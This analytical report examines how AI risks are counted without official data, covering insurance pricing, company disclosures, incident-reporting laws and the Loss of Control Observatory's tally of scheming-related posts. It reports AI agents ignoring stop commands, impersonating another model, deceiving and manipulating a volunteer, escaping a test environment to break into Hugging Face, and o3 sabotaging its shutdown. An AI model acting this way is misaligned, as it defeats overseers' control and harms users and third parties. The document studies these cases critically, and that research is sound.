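Insurers that sell AI cover need substitutes for past claims. They can estimate the cost of a claim from similar cases without AI, since a chatbot that leaks customer data may cost about as much as an employee who does. To estimate how often claims will occur, one paper recommends testing each customer's system in realistic conditions and counting its failures. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) instead uses assumed scenarios and checks its loss sizes against cyber claims and other outside records. It does not treat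 those records as evidence of how often AI agents fail, and it compares its approach to early insurance against cyber attacks, terrorism and pandemics.

Insurers have estimated risks from limited data before. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers had estimated that a serious reactor incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, and a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. The government's Reactor Safety Study estimated that a core melt would happen once in 20,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough because a serious incident need not be a core melt, but the accident at Three Mile Island was less surprising under the insurers' estimate.

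### How a biased index could reach a premium

The paper also uses public data to build a substitute for a rate of harm. Its incident index averages four series, each set to 1 in 2023: generative AI entries in the AI Incident Database, generative AI lawsuits, and two sets of disclosures, from OpenAI and Anthropic, about users' violations and the action taken. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and a similar index of usage had reached 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to 19.6 per cent of their 2023 level.

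Each series can rise or fall without any change in harm. According to the paper, under-reporting to the AI Incident Database probably now outweighs the effect of growing press interest. The company series rise when a company invests in finding violations, and they include harms that it prevented. The number of lawsuits depends on which cases lawyers think they can win.

The paper does not propose to price policies directly from the index, and it calls its data too noisy for strong conclusions. But an insurer without claims might be tempted to do so, and the paper's pricing formula shows what would follow:

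premium = (probability × severity × exposure × adjustments) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, exposure is the amount of AI use, and the adjustments account for the system's safeguards, the industry and the risk of many claims at once. Suppose a customer paid a $100,000 premium in 2023 and uses the same amount of AI in 2025. If the insurer lowers only the probability, in line with the index, the new premium depends on which data the index includes.

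| Data in the index | Incidents per unit of use, 2025 (2023 = 100) | Premium in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All series | 19.6 | $19,600 |
| Without the AI Incident Database | 30.9 | $30,900 |
| Without OpenAI's disclosures | 13.2 | $13,200 |
| Without the number of weekly ChatGPT users | 11.2 | $11,200 |

The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations the paper tested by dropping one or two series, so the decline is robust. The price varies too much to be called robust, with the highest premium in the table nearly three times the lowest.

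Such a test would not reveal a bias shared by several series. If the share of harms that get recorded had halved since 2023, the true harm per use would be 39.2 per cent of its earlier level, and the right premium would be $39,200. An insurer charging $19,600 would lose money on such policies. If detection had instead become more diligent, the insurer would overcharge the customer.

The index also doesn't measure the cost of each incident, which appears to be rising. In 2022 the best-known case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google, alleging that false claims in its AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and families have since brought wrongful death suits against AI companies. If the average claim became ten times as expensive while incidents per use fell to 19.6 per cent of their earlier level, the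 premium should almost double.

A company that uses an undercount in the Gordon–Loeb model to set its security budget may never learn what it should have spent, whereas an insurer discovers its mistakes when claims arrive.

### Numbers or liability

Claims can become useful statistics. In the 1980s American anaesthetists and their malpractice insurers began to pool records of settled claims, which existed only because patients could sue, and used them to write safer procedures. Doctors who adopted the procedures paid 15 to 25 per cent less for insurance. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many observers give the project much of the credit.

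What companies tell investors about AI risk may depend more on liability than on how often harms occur. Incident databases record harms to society about as often as false information from AI systems, yet company filings usually mention false information and almost never mention harms to society. A customer who relies on a chatbot's false answer can sue, but nobody in particular has a claim when public debate gets worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that insurers have no interest in the diffuse harms to society that public databases include, because nobody can bring them to court.

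Filings had no matching warning for 42 per cent of fraud incidents, many of them scams that criminals ran on someone else's platform. US law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and the victims bear the losses. Still, filings covered fraud better than discrimination or privacy, even though people can sue over those. The FBI's count cannot be the reason, because it came out in April 2026, after most of the filings.

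Liability also doesn't explain the timing. Warnings about discrimination and privacy spread across companies within about two years, although people had been able to sue over both for much longer. Liability is also a weak explanation for the behaviour of Amazon and Apple, which rarely disclosed AI risks even when their systems injured workers or failed customers. Filings are biased evidence of liability's influence, because companies write them partly to avoid being sued. In the survey, only 27 per cent of executives put legal liability among their most significant AI risks.

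A broader explanation than either fits best: boards attend to harms that can cost the company money, whether through a court, a hacker or lost customers. Companies then use figures to help decide how much to spend or charge. This would explain why executives can rank job losses from AI low even though they expect large ones and a private firm counts them every month. It would also explain why insurers acted on AI before they had any loss data. The evidence is indirect, because no study has compared what directors saw with what they then approved.

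If companies act mainly on harms that could cost them money, a new statistic on a harm that costs them nothing would have little effect on their budgets, and a credible threat of fines would have more. *Whose Risks Count?* recommends that public authorities hold companies to account in this way. The EU's Digital Services Act is an early test. Since August 2023 it has required very large online platforms to reduce risks to public debate and elections, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Of the 70 harms to society in the study since the start of 2024, 67 had no matching warning to investors. Some of the 70 may have had nothing to do with Europe, but so far the threat of fines has not led companies to mention most of these harms to investors.

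## Loss of control and slow social harms: AI risks without an official count

Company filings had named only 2 per cent of the harms to society in advance, and no government keeps a running count of those harms. Nor does any government keep one for loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, in ways those people cannot readily stop. Governments were paying for work on loss of control before anyone counted it, although both risks would get very little if money followed official statistics. Dependence on chatbots and damage to public debate have attracted much less money.

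### What companies have to report

Three laws come closest to creating an official count.

| Law | Who must report | What qualifies | Are totals published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems; providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | Nobody has to combine or publish the reports |
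| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Injury or death from loss of control or stolen models, harm from a catastrophic risk, some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The largest developers of such models | Broadly as in California | No duty to publish the reports |

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report for the governor and legislature that combines the incidents and removes identifying details.

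California's thresholds are high. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and a catastrophic risk is one that could seriously harm more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring also counts, but only if this markedly raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A coding agent that wipes a customer's database and gives a false account of it would not be counted. The first summary could easily contain no incidents, and readers could misread that zero just as they could misread New York's zero for AI layoffs.

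The European definition is wider, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it still excludes many harms that most people would call serious. Reports also go to different authorities depending on the type of system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027, and for some products until August 2028, so reports about these systems are likely to be rare for now. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports, not counting rules for single industries, such as NHTSA's order on car crashes.

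### A count made from posts on X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has made its own count through its Loss of Control Observatory. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the prototype worked. The researchers looked for scheming, which means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users do not share. They searched for it in conversations with AI systems that people had posted on the social network X.

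1. Software collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, used a word that suggested scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.
2. A cheap language model discarded the posts that were clearly irrelevant. The researchers told it to keep doubtful cases, and 183,420 posts survived.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5.
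4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

The paper's abstract refers to over 183,420 transcripts, but that is the number of posts left after screening by a cheap model. Fewer than one in 200 of those posts passed the next stage.

In one incident, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages despite several commands to stop. In another, a user asked an agent to start a different company's model. The agent failed to do so, then pretended to be that model for seven hours. The highest score, 8, went to an agent that published a blog post accusing a volunteer of prejudice after the volunteer rejected its proposed code for a widely used software library.

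Most of the incidents scored 5, the lowest score that qualified, so the total depends heavily on the threshold the researchers chose. A score of 5 means that scheming, or something related to it, is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary mistake, but that the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful.

| Lowest score counted | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 (the published threshold) | 698 |
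| 6 | 182 |
| 7 | 30 |
| 8 | 1 |

A score of 7 means the evidence would concern a sceptical expert, so a more cautious organisation could have reported 30 incidents from the same posts.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the 698 cases "scheming-related" rather than "scheming", because many involved an AI system openly ignoring instructions or hiding something harmless. The press, however, follows the observatory's name and reports them as loss of control incidents. A chatbot that falsely claims to have saved a file has misled its user, but the user has not lost control of it and can close the window.

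### What the fivefold rise could mean

The observatory found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that expressed any negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. After adjusting for the 1.7-fold growth in online discussion, incidents still rose about 2.9-fold.

The AI systems may have become more inclined to scheme, but people were also using many more agents. Developers released several during those five months, and an agent with access to someone's files can do things that a chatbot cannot. If the use of agents tripled while reporting grew in line with online discussion, harm per use did not rise. Only the AI companies know how many agent sessions took place, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that without this data they cannot say whether models became more prone to scheme.

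Growth in discussion is also an imperfect measure of growth in reporting, because it would not capture a change in habits, such as programmers starting to attach screenshots of what went wrong instead of just complaining.

### Fakes, mistakes and missing cases

The paper responds to several objections. People can fake screenshots, so the researchers instructed the model to mark down jokes, promotions and implausible evidence. Links to shared conversations are harder to fake, but they cannot show what an agent did outside a chat window. Users may mistake an error for scheming, so the model was also told to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. The researchers compare the result with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report side effects of medicines. Regulators cannot verify every report, but a sudden cluster can still alert them to a dangerous drug.

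This defence works better for spotting new behaviours than for producing a total. The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. Two human experts agreed fairly well with each other (0.70 on a version of Cohen's kappa), and Opus 4.6 agreed slightly better with their consensus (0.77). But 52 posts are too few to detect a low error rate, and even a low rate matters when nearly all the posts are irrelevant. If the model wrongly gave a passing score to one post in 1,000, it would add about 183 false reports to the 895.

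Errors at a steady rate would not explain the rise, though. Ignoring duplicates, they would account for about 31 cases in the first month and 53 in the last. Removing them would leave 34 and 266, nearly an eightfold increase. The growth is therefore more reliable than the total, unless the error rate rose as more people posted about agents' everyday failures.

The worst harms in the collection are the hardest to classify. Google's coding tool was asked to clear a cache and deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs. An AI tool at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt an environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that poor understanding of instructions could explain such cases as well as scheming could.

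The observatory also misses cases because it searches only X, whose users lean towards technology professionals, and because many programmers may not share their employers' conversations. The researchers think the true number is almost certainly higher than their count. That is probably right for agent misbehaviour in general, but whether it holds for scheming depends on how many of the 698 cases are ordinary errors.

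### A record in July

At the end of August 2026 the observatory published a new monthly figure. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives totals of 306 incidents in July, 158 in June and 1,664 so far in 2026. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that most of the incidents caused no significant harm, though a growing proportion showed more severe deception.

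Dividing each total by the number of days puts July in a different light.

| Period | Incidents | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 13 November 2025 to 8 February 2026 | 314 | 3.6 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |

July may well have the highest total of any calendar month. But if the observatory has kept its method, the daily rate was about the same as in late winter, and the near-doubling came after an unusually quiet June. Five observations are too few to support either the headline of a record or a claim that the problem has levelled off since March.

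PhoneArena (2026) reported that "UK regulators" wanted emergency measures, but the demand came from a think tank with a government grant. The OECD's monitor logged the observatory's announcement of 306 incidents as a single incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The figure also reached at least one part of a government directly, in a Royal Australian Air Force learning page that repeats the July total and adds that the true scale is probably higher.

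### Money that came before the count

Public funding for work on loss of control began years before the observatory, which has existed only since February 2026. The British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The same month, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that listed unintended problems of control among the dangers of advanced AI.

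By 2025 AISI had a budget of about £66 million a year. Britain's current fraud strategy has about £83 million a year to tackle a crime that the national survey counts in the millions. AISI's budget also covers biological weapons, cyber attacks and other risks, and the institute does not seem to publish how much goes to loss of control. One identifiable part of its work on loss of control is the Alignment Project, which AISI and its partners launched in July 2025 with £15 million to fund research on making AI systems follow their developers' intentions.

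The other two governments spent less, but they also began early. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American counterpart of AISI, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Its remit covers security testing and standards in general. The EU's AI Office opened in 2024 with plans for about 140 staff. In 2025 it advertised six contracts, worth roughly €9 million in total, for technical help with AI safety, including one specifically for loss of control.

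All of this came before the observatory's first results, so a count cannot have caused it. Instead, the count exists because a government body, AISI, already took the risk seriously. Shaffer Shane and colleagues thank AISI's Challenge Fund for paying for the prototype.

Two American senators, a Republican and a Democrat, also acted without an official count when they introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have the Department of Energy evaluate AI systems for "loss-of-control" scenarios. Two months later, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues tried to define the term in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), with a scale based on how many people an event affects and how hard it is to stop.

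Laboratory experiments and warnings from prominent researchers, rather than a statistic, persuaded these governments. The experiments had shown models deceiving their testers, and some of the researchers went to work for the new institutes. This resembles Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs and the knowledge brokers of Swedish climate policy more than a response to an indicator. The simple version of the neglect claim, that a risk without a number gets no funding, is therefore wrong here. A weaker version could still hold, because loss of control may be underfunded for a risk that could be catastrophic, and a trusted statistic might have brought more money sooner.

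No government is known to have cited the observatory's figures when increasing a budget. The observatory wants companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, and governments to take emergency powers to restrict AI services temporarily. Its March paper recommended more investment in monitoring.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI then acknowledged that its own models had got out of a test environment and carried out the break-in. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis dated three weeks later from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, lists the early reactions. A House subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing, a group of state attorneys general had told it to preserve its records, and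 campaigners had asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation. OpenAI had brought in two outside research organisations to examine how its models behaved. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued the company in November.

The observatory published its July total on 28 August, after the first of these reactions, and its earlier count had drawn no comparable response in Washington. The break-in moved officials more. It had a named victim, a company that admitted responsibility and investigators who could demand documents, all of which a total of 306 anonymous incidents lacks.

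It also affected investment by the AI companies. Verma (2026) notes in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems after agents escaped from tests that summer. She argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. Tightening test environments is the obvious response to such escapes, as airport screening was to hijackings, but it may leave other routes unwatched.

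Much of the official reaction consisted of letters, requests and a lawsuit. Congress had passed no law in response by early December, and any effect on public budgets would take longer to appear.

Coverage of the break-in from mid-July onwards probably led more people to post about agents that misbehaved, which would have raised the July count. The break-in itself, the most serious case of the year, could add at most one incident to the total, the same as a chatbot that lied about saving a file. It might add nothing to California's first official summary, since it caused no known injury and began in a test of hacking ability. Whether the law required a report would depend on how lawyers read the clause on deceptive models.

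### Harms without a date

Someone who comes to depend on a chatbot cannot say when the harm occurred, which makes it hard to record in a database of single events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, includes the case of a 14-year-old boy who formed a relationship with a chatbot over several months before his death by suicide. The study records the harm as loss of life and lists his dependence only in a separate field, as a failure of the product's design. If a child with the same dependence survives and the parents never contact a journalist or lawyer, the case is not recorded at all.

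The most common specific harm in the study was sexualised depiction, such as fake nude images of classmates, with 316 incidents, compared with 79 for compulsive use. Fake images leave evidence and lead to police reports, and the researchers warn against concluding from these counts that they do more damage than compulsive use.

Safety tests, like the databases, tend to miss harms that build up gradually. They usually check one reply at a time, but a chatbot can encourage dependence over weeks without any single reply breaking a rule.

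Damage to news and public debate is even harder to record. The study's codebook lists "erosion of trust in public information" as a possible harm to society, but the researchers assigned it to none of the 1,331 cases. This is weak evidence that the harm is rare. The study covers incidents involving children, where this harm is unlikely to appear, and nobody would file a report because the information they read had become slightly worse each month.

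Surveys can measure some of these conditions without an incident to count. The Reuters Institute at Oxford asks people in dozens of countries each year whether they trust most news most of the time, and about 40 per cent said they did in each of the three years to 2025. That stability could mean AI had done little damage to trust, or that something else had offset the damage. A trust survey cannot measure how much of a change AI caused, whereas a fraud survey can record events that happened to the respondents.

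The best figures on dependence on chatbots come from the companies that run them. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI defined the signs, wrote the software that detected them and chose when to publish, so the figure cannot be compared with any other company's.

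In 2025 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also looked for effects directly, in a four-week trial with about 1,000 people. The heaviest users of ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

### Who pays for work on slow harms

Public bodies fund work on these harms, but the amounts are small and hard to separate from other spending. In 2024, AISI announced £8.5 million in grants for research on making society more resilient to AI, on topics from deepfakes to failures in finance. Two of the EU's six contracts covered harmful manipulation and the wider social risks of AI. Neither AISI nor the AI Office seems to publish a figure for dependence or for damage to public debate.

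Staff time spent on these risks is easier to trace. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to children. The inquiry followed lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, so here too individual cases drew attention to a risk, as a statistic might have done.

A California law that Governor Newsom signed in October 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. The state will publish the data, which will be an official statistic about chatbots and distress, but it will measure how often the companies' software responded. A company's count will rise if it improves its detection and could be close to zero if it ignores warning signs. The data will also leave out users who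 become dependent on a chatbot but never reach a crisis.

Neither loss of control nor the slow harms had an official count, yet governments created institutes with a duty to study loss of control. The most likely reason is that some experts think loss of control could kill a great many people, while the slow harms are less dramatic and fall to separate departments for health, education, media and consumer protection. A similar division of responsibility hampered work on newborn deaths and stillbirths. Some of the difference may be justified, since the evidence that chatbots cause lasting dependence is still limited. But the evidence is limited partly because little is spent on research, so it is a poor reason for keeping that spending low.

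### Test results as a substitute

Without a count, officials can look at how AI systems behave in tests. Because the number of attempts is known, tests can produce a rate, which the observatory cannot. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after the break-in at Hugging Face and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had gained access to real organisations' systems without permission.

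The rate may be misleadingly low because it is calculated over all runs, including any in which the model had no internet connection and so could not have escaped. In the six runs that went wrong, a mistake in the set-up had left the internet connected. If only 1 per cent of all runs had such a connection, the rate among those runs would be one in 235.

Other alarming test results depend on conditions that a headline would omit. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 attempts. When the researchers made it clearer that shutdown took priority over the task, sabotage became less common, though some models still did it. The 79% figure describes one model under one set of instructions, but someone who read it in a briefing might take it for the chance that an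 AI system will refuse to be switched off.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and that many experiments show what a model can do when pushed, not how often it does so in ordinary use. A falling rate of bad behaviour could mean that models are safer or that they are better at recognising tests.

### Warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale for loss of control over AI, like those that governments use for terrorism. They define seven warning signs, including deception, manipulation and acquiring resources without permission. At Level 0 there is no sign of loss of control anywhere. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research, and Level 2 covers isolated cases in real use. The scale ends at Level 5, where control has fundamentally failed and harm is widespread. In February 2026 they declined to say which level the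 world had reached.

In August their institute rated three recent episodes, including the Hugging Face break-in, at Level 2, which is hard to reconcile with the scale in the February report. The case the institute considered most worrying came from AISI's own testing, in which an agent invented online identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The institute identified three warning signs in that case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. The February report lists three or more signs in a single case under Level 4, and two or more in the same system under Level 3.

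The institute may have had good reasons for the lower rating. The agents were under test, AISI found no resulting harm, and Level 4 also refers to widespread incidents. But the scale is unclear enough about how the conditions for each level combine that two careful readers could place the same case two levels apart. A minister who saw only "Level 2" on a chart would not know that the case could have been rated Level 4.

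A level can also become uninformative if nobody is willing to lower it. The United States used a colour-coded scale for terrorism from 2002 to 2011, and the national level never fell below yellow, the middle of five colours, so the public had little reason to act on it. An official who lowered the level would have been blamed for any attack that followed, and whoever maintains an AI scale would have the same incentive not to lower it.

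### Expert estimates

The remaining substitute for an official count is to ask experts for a probability. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a national priority. Surveys produce figures of that size, but the answers depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5 per cent. Other respondents, asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. Losing control of AI is only one way that outcome could happen, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first.

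Estimates also depend on which experts are asked. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while people with a strong record of forecasting other events put it at 0.38 per cent. Reactor engineers could base their estimates on recorded failures of pumps and generators, but nobody has comparable records for the steps that would lead to a catastrophic loss of control. Even without such records, a figure of 5 per cent would be easy to repeat, and later estimates would probably stay close to it.

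Mengesha and colleagues suggest publishing the direction of a risk instead of a number. They call a risk escalating if harm per use is rising while exposure holds steady or grows, and mitigating if exposure grows while harm per use holds steady or falls. If the range experts consider plausible spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no estimate and treating the risk as unclassifiable. Loss of control would probably be unclassifiable, because the use of agents is clearly growing but nobody outside the companies knows the harm per use. That label would be more accurate than any of the numbers above, but a department could hardly use it to justify a budget request to a finance ministry that expects a number.
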